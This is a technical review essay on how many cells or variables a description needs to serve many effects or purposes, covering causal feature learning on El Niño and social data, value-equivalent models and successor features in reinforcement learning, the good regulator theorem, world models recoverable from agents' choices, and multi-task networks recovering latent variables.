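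But the algorithm returned four cells because the researchers asked for four, a choice that Chalupka calls "rather arbitrary". Kinney and Watson would base such choices on what is at stake for a decision-maker. The researchers also varied the number of cells from 2 to 16. With two or three, no cell matched El Niño or La Niña well. Above four, the match kept improving slowly, and each best-matching cell lay inside the previous one, so the algorithm was cutting El Niño into finer pieces.

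Chalupka takes this as a sign of finer structure within El Niño, and other climate researchers have proposed that there are several types. But a smoothly graded effect, like the lamp whose probability of lighting rises a little with every microstate, would also yield finer slices each time one asked for more cells. The nested cells are consistent with both explanations, and neither explanation implies that four is the right number.

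The researchers also checked the number of cells by shuffling the dates, so that the winds were no longer related to the temperatures, and again asking for four cells of each kind. All four wind cells then gave almost the same temperature probabilities. For one temperature cell, for example, the probabilities ranged from 0.075 to 0.084. The merging rule therefore combines the four wind cells into one. With the dates in the right order, the four wind cells give clearly different probabilities, which suggests that at least four are needed, though the check doesn't set an upper limit.

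The four cells also preserve less information than the fundamental partition would. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* groups wind maps by the average temperature map they predict, not by the full distribution. A wind pattern that reliably brings mild warming could therefore share a cell with one that brings either strong warming or none. The match with El Niño tests only the average temperature of one region, not all 495 temperatures.

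The data also do not establish that the wind cells are causes. Nobody intervened on the wind, and sea temperatures influence the wind in turn by changing air pressure. The coarsening theorem does not cover such feedback.

The study's most important limitation for the question of many effects is that sea temperature is the only kind of effect it includes. Chalupka notes that replacing sea temperature with average US income would change the wind cells, unless the wind affected income entirely through the same wind patterns. If rainfall, fisheries and income each depended on different features of the wind, their common refinement could have far more than four cells, even if each effect needed only four.

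### Job training, newspapers and redlining

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) applied the method to three datasets about people. It used a clustering routine that requires the user to choose the number of clusters, so its results, like the El Niño cells, can't show how many cells there are.

In a well-known trial of job training, the microstate combined a person's age, education and whether they received the training, and the effect was the change in their income. Huang and colleagues tried two, three and four clusters. Many untreated people under 20 were in the same cluster as treated people of that age, which suggests that the training made little difference to their income. A conventional regression also showed a difference by age, with an estimated gain from training about $2,900 larger for people above the average age than for those below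 it (standard error about $1,100). In this case, the clusters captured a difference in effects that an average over everyone would hide.

The boundaries of the clusters were less reliable. With four clusters, one contained only untreated people. Huang and colleagues then sorted the income changes into bins before clustering, and looked for that cluster again with 13 different numbers of bins, from 10 to 435. It reappeared only with 218 and 435 bins. They attribute this partly to randomness in the algorithm and say the cluster is more likely to appear with more bins, but a cluster that appears so inconsistently is weak evidence of a real boundary.

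The second dataset came from an experiment that randomly assigned 3,347 people to receive a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, the more conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. Huang and colleagues replaced the participants' background characteristics with between 3 and 12 clusters and estimated each paper's effect on political attitudes. The estimates for the *Post* hardly changed with the number of clusters, but neither paper had a statistically significant effect in any version. Because assignment was random, the estimated average effects should also stay about the same however coarsely one describes the participants, so their stability is little evidence that the clusters kept the characteristics that matter.

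Only the third dataset had two outcomes, the poverty rate and the median house value in US census tracts. Huang and colleagues estimated how each responds to a rise in a tract's score for redlining, the historical practice of grading neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages. Neither estimated effect was significant. They did not combine the clusters for the two outcomes into a common refinement, which could have shown how the number of cells grows when a second effect is added.

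When the exact partition merges nothing, Huang and colleagues offer an approximate partition that they argue always exists. It rests on a version of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a theorem about large networks. By the lemma, the causes and the effects can be divided into cells so that, for most pairs of cells, the average probability barely changes when each cell is replaced with any sizeable part of it. The maximum number of cells depends on the tolerance but not on the number of microstates.

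The lemma guarantees compactness only for averages over many microstates. If every microstate had its own random effects, unrelated to those of any other, the averages over large groups would all be nearly equal. A few cells would then satisfy the lemma, even if no two microstates in them had the same effects.

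## Many purposes: coarsening for agents and planners

Coarsening with tolerances, preset numbers of clusters or averages discards small differences regardless of what depends on them. Kinney and Watson prefer to judge which differences matter by their relevance to a decision. In their example, a person chooses between smoking Marlboros, smoking another brand and not smoking, and the effect is age at death. Each entry in the table gives the probability of dying at that age and, in brackets, the utility of making that choice and dying at that age.

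| Choice | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) | 1,772 |
| Other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) | 1,729 |
| Nothing | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) | 1,947 |

The last column is the sum of each utility times its probability. Not smoking has the highest total, although this person enjoys smoking and, for any given age at death, would rather have smoked.

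The exact merging rule keeps all three choices separate because the two kinds of cigarette give different probabilities, though never by more than 0.004. On the effect side, causal feature learning merges outcomes that are equally likely after every choice. It would put deaths before 50 and deaths at 90 or over in the same cell, because their probabilities happen to be identical here. Kinney and Watson object to both results.

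Their alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, merges two choices if both maximize expected utility or if neither does. That leaves two cells, smoking and not smoking. Outcomes merge only if the person values them equally under every choice, so the four age groups stay separate. However many choices a single agent has, describing them never takes more than two cells.

### Several agents, each with a favourite

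Suppose a second person gets 200 more utility from Marlboro at every age. Marlboro's expected utility rises to 1,972, which is higher than that of not smoking. This person's partition separates Marlboro from the other two choices, and its common refinement with the first person's partition puts all three choices in separate cells.

If each of m agents has exactly one best option, each best option gets its own cell and all the remaining options share another. The common refinement therefore has at most m + 1 cells. Forty agents choosing among a million options need at most 41 cells, compared with up to 821 for forty half-planes and nearly a million for forty random effects. Such agents are like the effects in Rényi's extreme case, each of which is yes for only one microstate.

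The limit does not hold if options can tie for best. An agent's set of best options can then be any group of options, so whether an option belongs to it is an ordinary yes-or-no effect, and m agents can produce up to 2^m cells.

Some options stay merged no matter how many agents there are. Suppose four treatments give a 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% chance of recovery, and the agents care only about whether the patient recovers. Those who want recovery prefer the last treatment, those who want the opposite prefer the first, and those who are indifferent rank all four equally. The two middle treatments therefore share a cell for every such agent, although the exact merging rule separates them.

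This coarsening is safe only while the best option is available. If the 90% treatment runs out, a doctor who knows only that the other three are "not best" has no reason to prefer any of them. Picking one at random gives the patient about a 37% chance of recovery, when 60% was possible. To allow for one missing option, the description must also identify the second best, which takes three cells. Allowing for any r missing options takes r + 2 cells, and allowing for every possible shortage requires separating all options with different expected utilities.

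Kinney and Watson's algorithm keeps more distinctions between choices than their definition does. It predicts the utility of each choice from data and clusters choices with similar predictions, so with enough clusters it preserves the ranking of choices. When they learn from observational data, they also start by grouping choices with equal expected utility. An experimenter then tests each group, and only the last step merges the groups into best and not best.

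### Models that give the right updates

A planner also has to describe the situations it may end up in. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by interacting with an environment, usually treats the world as a Markov decision process. This has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each step gives a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π fixes the probability of each action in each state. Its value function v_π gives the expected total discounted reward starting from each state.

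A planner can find v_π by repeating an update called the Bellman operator. Given any guess v at the value of each state, the operator returns a new guess:

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s,A) + γ v(S′)].

Here the policy determines the action A, and the transition probabilities determine the next state S′. Repeating the update brings the guess closer to v_π, whatever the initial guess.

A learned model gives a planner rewards and transition probabilities to use in place of the true ones. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that models should differ only where their intended use requires it. They choose a set of policies and a set of functions v, and call two models value equivalent if both models give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in these sets.

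Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, but a model predicts that it always leads to state z. If v assigns 0 to x, 10 to y and 5 to z, the expected value of the next state is 5 under both the true probabilities and the model, so the model gives the right update even though it always predicts the wrong state. A second function that assigns 0, 10 and 0 to the same states reveals the error, because the true expected value is 5 but the model's is 0.

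A model that fits the transitions better can be worse for planning. For example, one imperfect model of an action might give x, y and z probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a model, selects the first because it makes the observed transitions more probable. But under the original v, the next state's expected value is 4.5 under the first model and 5, the correct value, under the second. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model.

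### How fast the freedom runs out

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, much as adding effects can only refine a partition. Grimm and colleagues work out how quickly it shrinks when the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities are uncertain. Take m policies, none of which is a mixture of the others even if the weights may vary from state to state, and k functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The dimension of the set of equivalent models is then at most

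|S|(|S||A| − mk),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

A model with 10 states and 2 actions has 20 rows of transition probabilities, one for each state-action pair. Each row has 10 entries that must sum to one, so the model has 200 entries but only 180 free dimensions. To give the right updates for two policies and three functions, it must correctly predict each function's expected value at the next state, from every state and under both policies. This gives 60 equations. The bound subtracts these from the 200 entries, leaving at most 140 dimensions. With two policies and ten functions, it leaves none, so only the true model remains.

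The bound doesn't use the fact that each row sums to one. If no weighted sum of the three functions is constant, the row sums give 20 more independent equations, so at most 120 dimensions are free. Under the same condition, nine functions are enough to determine the model.

The relevant measure of the target functions is the linear dimension of their span, the set of all their weighted sums. A model that gives the right updates for three functions also gives them for every weighted sum of the three, so a million such sums impose no more equations than the original three functions. Adding a constant to a function also imposes no new equations, because the probabilities in a row always sum to one.

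Similarly, when there are two actions, every policy is a weighted mix of two policies, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second, with weights that may differ from state to state. Those two policies therefore cover all the others. If only the first is required, the functions contain no information about the second action, and 90 dimensions stay free however many functions there are.

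The theorem compares models of a fixed set of states and doesn't merge any of them. Two equivalent models can both have all ten states, and a small span doesn't imply that any states can share a cell. A single value function that assigns a different number to every state spans only one dimension, yet it puts every state in its own cell, as the packed number 4a + 2b + c does.

### Every reward, or rewards built from a few features

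If a planner must handle any reward function, it can't merge any two states without losing information about their value. To separate x from y, let the reward be 1 for each step spent in x and 0 everywhere else. Starting from y, the first reward comes at least one step later, so the best achievable value at y is at most γ times the value at x, and the two differ because the discount factor γ is below 1. Defining such a reward function for all but one state is enough to separate every pair.

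A planner that needs only the best action can sometimes merge more states. If every action has the same consequences from x as from y, then the same action is best in both for any reward that depends only on the state. But if rewards may also depend on the action, a reward function can make pressing a button best in x and leaving it alone best in y, so the two states need separate cells again.

Real purposes may vary much less than this. Suppose every reward function is a weighted sum of d features of the state:

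r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_d φ_d(s).

For a delivery robot, the features might be parcels delivered and energy used, with different customers attaching different weights to each. Because an expected total of weighted sums is the weighted sum of the expected totals, the value of a policy is

v_π(s) = w₁ψ₁(s) + w₂ψ₂(s) + … + w_d ψ_d(s),

where ψᵢ(s) is the expected discounted total of feature i when the robot starts in s and follows π. Researchers in reinforcement learning call these totals successor features. If the robot's policy yields totals of 8 parcels and 5 units of energy from some state, a customer who gains 2 per parcel and loses 1 per unit of energy values that state at 11. A customer who gains 1 and loses 3 values it at −7. Neither needs a new prediction about where the robot will go.

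For a fixed policy, d numbers per state are therefore enough for infinitely many reward functions. But the best policy usually changes with the weights, and each policy has its own successor features. The best achievable value is the highest of the weighted sums over all policies, which is generally not a weighted sum itself. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are already 1,024 policies that always take the same action in the same state, so a planner saves much more if it can consider only a few policies.

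With two policies and three features, the value functions for all possible weights span at most six dimensions. Each of the model's 20 rows must therefore satisfy at most six equations besides summing to one, so if every transition has some chance of occurring, at least 60 of the 180 dimensions remain free. A model can be wrong along all of these free dimensions and still evaluate both policies correctly for every customer.

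Successor features reduce the number of linear dimensions, but not necessarily the number of cells. If expected energy use differs for every starting state, two numbers per state describe everything the customers care about, but no two states merge. Someone also has to choose the features beforehand. A customer who cares about noise adds a feature, and if each new customer cares about something new, the number of features grows as fast as the number of customers.

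### A memory for games not yet chosen

In the cases above, the designer knew the range of purposes when choosing the description. An agent may instead have to store information before learning what it is for. John Wentworth took up this problem while repairing a result from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says the 1970 paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

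A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to a system to control some outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. A regulator that produces two different outcomes from the same state of the system could lower the entropy by always producing the one that is more common overall. The best regulator without needless randomness therefore gives a fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

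*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that this is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that copied its input would qualify, and so would one that gave the same response to every state, which would merge all the states into one cell. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. One commenter on the piece imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, while one that tries to clean up may succeed only some of the time and so score worse.

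Wentworth replaces low entropy with high expected utility and splits the information into two rounds. The regulator first receives some data about the system and stores a summary of them. Further data then arrive and determine which "game" the regulator has to play, meaning which decision problem it faces. It chooses its response from the stored summary and the new data alone. The result depends on four conditions:

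- the regulator plays every game optimally;
- it has to carry the first data forward in memory until it decides;
- it stores as little information as it can without playing any worse;
- for any two sets of first-round data that imply different probabilities for the state of the system, the best way to play differs in at least one possible game.

The posterior is the set of probabilities that someone should assign to the states after seeing the data. Under Wentworth's conditions, the memory holds exactly the posterior, in some encoding. If two sets of data give the same posterior, every game has the same solution under both, and a minimal memory merges them. If they give different posteriors, the fourth condition guarantees that some game must be played differently under each, so the memory has to distinguish them. Each game partitions the possible first-round data by how best to play that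 game, and the common refinement of these partitions groups the data by posterior.

Suppose the system is tomorrow's weather, the first data are today's instrument readings, and each game offers a bet that pays 1 if it rains. A bet priced at 0.3 is worth taking if the probability of rain is above 0.3. If every game offers this bet, the memory needs only two cells, one for taking the bet and one for declining it. With prices of 0.3 and 0.6, it needs three. The memory needs to separate a 50% chance of rain from a 51% chance only if some game has a price between the two.

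This example also shows when a few variables are enough for many games. If a game has two options, the difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities, so the boundary between choosing one and choosing the other is flat. The posterior of a system with D + 1 states has D free numbers, and each game is a half-space in those D dimensions. If the weather can be dry, rainy or snowy, D is 2, so two numbers are enough for any number of two-option games, as two coordinates were for the half-planes.

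A system with 20 yes-or-no parts has 1,048,576 states, so specifying its posterior can take 1,048,575 numbers. It takes only 20 if the parts are independent of each other given the data. Playing many games doesn't create this independence, though it may reward an agent for exploiting it.

The theorem also takes the states of the system as given. The games may depend on the state but not directly on the first-round data, so the memory can drop details of the data that are uninformative about the state. If the only states are "rain" and "no rain", the memory can keep the chance of rain and discard the temperature reading used to calculate it. If a later game could be about temperature, the state would have to include temperature from the start.

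In practice, the fourth condition may hold only in part. Another commenter applies the theorem to a neural network in training, where part of the network compresses the first-round data and stores the result for the second round. As training goes on, that part should increasingly store only the information that has so far affected performance. Wentworth calls this basically correct, but adds that applying the theorem to a particular network requires careful setup. He regards a separate question as more promising: when does a regulator's model mirror the internal structure of its environment? His theorem doesn't answer this because it determines only what information the memory holds, not how that information is encoded.

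### Recovering the world from an agent's choices

A learned policy may have no identifiable memory, so *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) looks only at what an agent does when given different goals. It shows that we can approximately recover the environment's transition probabilities from a sufficiently capable agent's choices, even if nobody built a model into the agent.

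The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions, now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives, and the depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

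To find the probability P that action a in state s leads to s′, Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to repeatedly return to s and take action a, for a fixed number of trials, say 100. It achieves one goal if at most r trials lead to s′, and the other if more than r do. The agent has to commit to one goal, and its actions show which.

If P is 0.3, about 30 of the 100 attempts will lead to s′. When r is 10, "more than r" is the better bet, and when r is 50, "at most r" is. A perfect agent switches at about r = 30, and dividing the switching point by 100 recovers P. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, but if it switched much too early or too late, it would fail too often. The error in the recovered probability is at most

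√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition probability P of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even at a failure rate of 0.9, the error at the greater depth is at most about 0.022. For rare transitions, the bound can be larger than P. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.005, roughly five times P, so the agent may not have learned that the transition can happen at all.

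The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state at the next step. It makes the same choice whether its two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, to put any useful limit on an individual transition probability.

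They also tested a simplified version of their procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests good average performance may be enough to recover the probabilities accurately, at least in small environments.

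What an agent must keep track of depends largely on its goals. Here the goals refer to every state and every transition individually, so together they distinguish any two environments with different transition probabilities, just as the set of all reward functions distinguishes any two states. Suppose instead that the states are the tiles of a building's floor, every goal refers only to rooms, and all tiles in a room have the same probability of leading to any given other room. An agent could then be optimal while keeping track only of rooms, and its choices would reveal nothing about movement between tiles.

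Even when the goals mention every state, the recovered model is only a table of transition probabilities between whole states. It doesn't determine which variables make up a state. Richens and colleagues note that if a state consists of two variables, almost every such table is compatible with either one causing the other. They also caution that the theorem shows that the policy contains the information in the table, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

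### Agents that can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. The agent may act at random, provided its failure rate is below one half, and it may see observations that depend on the state instead of the state itself. The recovered probabilities still approach the true ones as the goals get deeper, with an error proportional to 1/√n. The failure rate is limited because an agent that fails half the time could decide every either-or goal by tossing a coin, and its choices would then carry no information.

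Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Richens and colleagues use goals with a huge number of alternatives, since 30 successes in 100 attempts can occur in many orders. Cifuentes offers the agent just two sequences, either r attempts that all lead to s′ or t attempts that all fail to. If P is 0.3, a single success has probability 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.343, and four have probability 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices narrow P to between about 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

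The extension to hidden states implies, surprisingly, that the agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. It needs knowledge only for the first action, when it has to pick the likelier of the two alternatives. He suspects that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

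The goals still refer to the true states, however, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, and every state produces the same observation, the best policy is the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody can recover them from it. Between these extremes, some transitions affect what the agent will observe and others don't. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover from an agent whose goals concern only its observations.

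## Many random classifications of a few latent variables

The results on planning concern what a capable agent must keep track of, but learning what a trained network actually tracks requires experiments. Natural data make this difficult because nobody knows how many variables the tasks share. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) avoided this problem by inventing both the variables and the tasks, and their design started a line of similar experiments. They generated each input from five latent variables, which are numbers the network never receives directly. Every task is a yes-or-no question about those variables.

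An autoencoder first scrambled the five variables by turning them into the activity of 500 units. It was trained to spread that activity over as many directions as possible without losing information. Only about 4% of the units respond to any one input. The activity has about 190 dimensions by the participation ratio, a measure that equals n when activity varies equally in n directions and falls as the variation concentrates in fewer of them.

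A second network received this activity and learned P tasks at once. For each task, Johnston and Fusi drew a random flat boundary through the centre of the five-dimensional latent space and labelled the points on one side "yes". They then studied the representation in the network's 50-unit layer just before the outputs.

With one task, the representation collapsed onto a line that had the two answers at opposite ends. A single yes-or-no task needs only two cells, and the network had discarded most other distinctions. With two tasks, the representation was mostly two-dimensional, and with ten it resembled the original layout of the latent variables fairly closely.

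### Two tests of generalisation

A network can answer every question correctly from a tangled code in which the latent variables are hard to find. To rule this out, Johnston and Fusi chose a new random boundary, trained a linear classifier on it with inputs from one half of the latent space, and tested the classifier on the other half. In a stricter test, they fitted weighted sums of the 50 activities to the values of the five latent variables on one half and measured the fit on the other by r². An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On the scrambled input, both methods work well in the half used for fitting and poorly in the other half.

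Johnston and Fusi conclude that the network recovers the latent space once the number of tasks, P, is at least five. With fewer tasks, some direction in the latent space runs parallel to every boundary. Moving in that direction changes no answer, so the tasks can't require all five variables. But the scores rise more gradually than the conclusion suggests. The classification score passes 90% with eight tasks, and the regression score passes an r² of 0.8 with nine.

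Because every boundary passes through the centre, doubling all five latent variables changes no answer, so the tasks contain no information about a point's distance from the centre. Johnston and Fusi take the regression score as a sign that the network preserved this distance anyway. However, a score of 0.8 doesn't establish this, because in five dimensions most points lie at similar distances from the centre, and a representation that kept only each point's direction could reach an r² of about 0.9. When Johnston and Fusi moved the boundaries off centre, so that the answers did depend on distance, nine tasks were enough to pass both thresholds.

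Less informative training slightly raised the number of tasks needed. The network needed 14 tasks to pass both thresholds when each task applied to only half of the latent space. When each training example came with the answer to only one randomly chosen task, it needed 11 for classification and 14 for regression. Networks that learned from rewards instead of correct answers needed about 10.

### Why the answers have few dimensions

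Johnston and Fusi's explanation starts from how often two tasks agree. If the perpendiculars to two boundaries meet at an angle of θ degrees, the correlation between the two sets of answers is 1 − θ/90, which is 1/3 at 60 degrees. If the answers were weighted sums of the latent variables instead of yes or no, their correlation would be cos θ. The correlation between yes-or-no answers is close to 2/π times that, which gives 0.318 at 60 degrees. The approximation is good unless the boundaries are nearly parallel, which is rare for random boundaries in a space with many dimensions.

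The answers therefore vary together almost like P weighted sums of five variables, and such sums have a linear dimension of at most five. Training strengthens the part of the representation that helps predict the answers, and most of that part lies in P or five dimensions, whichever is smaller.

"Almost" is needed because the answers strictly have linear dimension P. Each answer jumps at its own boundary, where the others stay constant, so no weighted sum of the others can reproduce it. The best weighted sum of the five latent variables accounts for only 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in any one answer. Five dimensions in the representation are still enough because the network passes a weighted sum through a smooth threshold at each output.

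### Random grids, curved boundaries and images

Training a network on tasks that depend on the same five variables does not always make it recover them. Johnston and Fusi split the range of each latent variable into two equally likely parts, which divided the space into 32 chambers, and labelled each chamber "yes" or "no" at random. Networks trained on 15 of these grid tasks did not recover the latent variables. When each range was split into three parts, giving 243 chambers, the representation resembled the latent space even less.

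The common refinement of the grid tasks never has more than 32 cells, however many tasks there are, while 15 random boundaries through the centre make 2,942. But the grid tasks take up more linear dimensions. Knowing the answer to one barely helps predict the answer to another, so each task adds roughly one dimension, up to a limit of 31 for 32 chambers. Correlation between tasks made the network's representation compact, and having few cells did not have the same effect.

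The correlated tasks can still dominate when they are in the minority. Johnston and Fusi trained networks on 15 tasks with flat boundaries together with a growing number of grid tasks. Even with more than 45 grid tasks, the latent variables remained easy to read out and the generalisation scores fell only moderately. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the network solves the flat-boundary tasks with one shared structure and adds a small separate component for each grid task. This matters because realistic sets of effects probably include some that share variables and some that don't.

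Curved boundaries fall between these extremes. Johnston and Fusi made them by drawing smooth random functions of the latent variables and labelling a point "yes" where the function was positive. With 15 such tasks, the classification test gave better-than-chance results at every degree of curvature they tried. The regression test beat chance at many degrees of curvature, but less consistently. Networks trained on strongly curved boundaries can thus recover the rough arrangement of the latent space without recovering exact values.

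They also tried images of chairs and of simple white shapes on black, first passing them through a network already trained to recognise objects. The tasks depended on three continuous variables: horizontal position, vertical position, and either the size of the shape or the rotation of the chair. Neither the pixels nor the pretrained network's output passed the tests. After training on the tasks, classification generalised strongly and regression moderately well. Both tests still gave good results for kinds of shape that were not in the training data, but only the classification test did for new chairs.

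### From probabilities to distances

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, prove that networks of a certain kind must recover the latent variables. Their setting adds noise and time. A point x in D dimensions stays fixed during a trial, and the network receives a series of measurements, each equal to x plus random error of size σ in every direction. Some fixed function scrambles each measurement before the network receives it, but never gives two different measurements the same scrambled form. The theorem has four main assumptions:

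- there are at least D tasks, each with a flat boundary;
- the perpendiculars to the boundaries span all D dimensions, so a set of parallel lines in a plane wouldn't do;
- σ is above zero;
- for every task, the network outputs the correct probability that the answer is yes, given all the measurements so far.

The proof begins with the best estimate of x after t measurements. This is their average, μ, and its uncertainty in each direction is σ/√t, provided that no location was more plausible than any other beforehand. Let k be the distance from μ to a task's boundary, positive on the yes side and negative on the no side. The correct probability of "yes" is then

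Φ(k√t/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An estimate far on the yes side gives a probability near 1, and an estimate exactly on the boundary gives 0.5. Because Φ always rises with distance, each probability corresponds to exactly one distance, and anyone who knows σ and t can calculate it:

k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(probability).

Each distance confines μ to a flat surface parallel to the task's boundary. If the perpendiculars to these boundaries span all D dimensions, the surfaces meet at a single point. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to locating a phone from its distances to several cell towers. Since the outputs determine μ and the network computes them from its internal state, that state must also determine μ. The scrambling doesn't affect this argument because it destroys no information.

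In two dimensions, take σ = 0.2 and four measurements, so that σ/√t is 0.1. Suppose the network gives these probabilities for three boundaries:

| Yes side of the boundary | Probability of yes | Standard deviations from the boundary | Distance k |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0 | 0.841 | 1 | 0.10 |
| x₂ > 0 | 0.309 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ > 0 | 0.579 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The top row puts μ on the line x₁ = 0.1, and the middle row puts it on the line x₂ = −0.05, so μ is (0.1, −0.05). The sloping boundary doesn't constrain μ any further, because 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 is already 0.02.

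The extra boundary helps when the outputs are slightly wrong. If the network gave 0.655 for the sloping boundary, the implied distance would be 0.04, and no point would fit all three distances. The least-squares estimate would be (0.106, −0.042), so an error of 0.02 in one distance would move the estimate by only 0.01. Vafidis and colleagues expect the error in the recovered point to shrink in proportion to 1/√P as tasks are added, if the errors in the outputs are independent and average zero.

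Without noise, the points (0.1, −0.05) and (0.4, −0.05) would both give the answers yes, no and yes with certainty, as would every other point in the same wedge between two of the boundaries. The outputs would identify the wedge but not the position within it.

In terms of the merging rule, noise turns each task from a yes-or-no effect into a graded one, like the lamp whose chance of lighting rose a little with every microstate. D such effects are enough to put every value of μ in its own cell. The network can still discard nearly everything else about the measurements, because any two series with the same length and average give identical probabilities for all tasks. Twenty measurements in two dimensions contain 40 numbers, but the tasks depend only on the two coordinates of their average.

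### How literally to take the theorem

Containing μ in a form that a weighted sum can recover is a stronger property than containing it in some form. To get this property, Vafidis and colleagues use the fact that the sigmoid, the usual output function for yes-or-no tasks, has almost the same shape as Φ. The weighted sum that feeds each output is then roughly proportional to the distance from the task's boundary, and a further weighted sum of those distances gives μ. If the boundaries are random and P is much larger than D, the directions that represent different latent variables also become perpendicular.

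These results are less exact for points far from a boundary. With σ = 0.2 and the 20 measurements that Vafidis and colleagues use in their experiments, a point 0.3 from a boundary is 6.7 standard deviations away, and the chance that it lies on the other side is about one in a hundred billion. The theorem requires the network to output that probability correctly, but 1.6 million training trials are too few to teach it the difference between one in a hundred billion and one in a billion. The sigmoid also stops resembling Φ in this range, where the correct output needs more than twice the weighted sum that the approximation gives. In practice, a network must get most of its information about location from fairly close boundaries.

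More noise should then help, because it makes distant boundaries informative. Vafidis and colleagues increased the noise σ during training, kept it at 0.2 for testing, and found that the latent variables generalised better to new regions. With extra noise, three tasks could do as well as twelve. But accuracy on the tasks fell to the low 90s in percent, so the networks that best represented the latent space were not the most accurate at the tasks.

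Another experiment supports the role of distance more directly. Vafidis and colleagues trained networks to report a running measure of confidence for each boundary, which amounts to reporting the distance from it. These networks did better than networks trained on yes-or-no answers when there were few tasks, and about equally well when there were many.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

The main experiments used recurrent networks, which process one measurement at a time and carry an internal state forward. With two latent variables, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to that state using points from three quadrants of the latent space and tested it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted on all four quadrants. Remaining noise would limit even a perfect average of 20 measurements to about 0.976, so the networks came close to the best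 possible score.

A network can store its estimate in internal states that stay unchanged when the input stops. In a network trained on 24 tasks, these states formed a two-dimensional sheet, with each position on the sheet corresponding to a position in the latent space. A small push along the sheet persists, while a push away from it quickly dies out. This makes the sheet a continuous attractor, which lets the network hold its current estimate and adjust it as each measurement arrives. Most individual units responded to both latent variables, so the two-dimensional structure appears only in the activity of the units as a whole.

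With fewer tasks (P) than latent variables (D), the decoder did badly in unseen regions. Once P reached D, recurrent networks improved sharply when D was small and more gradually when it was large. Small GPT-2-style transformers were almost perfect as soon as P reached D, and their directions for different latent variables were already close to perpendicular. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the "unique world understanding abilities" of transformers. The experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim, because its transformers have a single layer and the best estimate is a plain average of the measurements in any order, which a transformer's attention mechanism can easily calculate.

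A recurrent network trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional sheet. Without noise, a single measurement determines the point exactly, so the network doesn't need to accumulate evidence over time. This result agrees with the theorem, whose guarantee requires noise, but training can often find the latent variables without noise. Johnston and Fusi's networks had no noise in their inputs and still passed both generalisation tests, with a few more tasks than latent variables.

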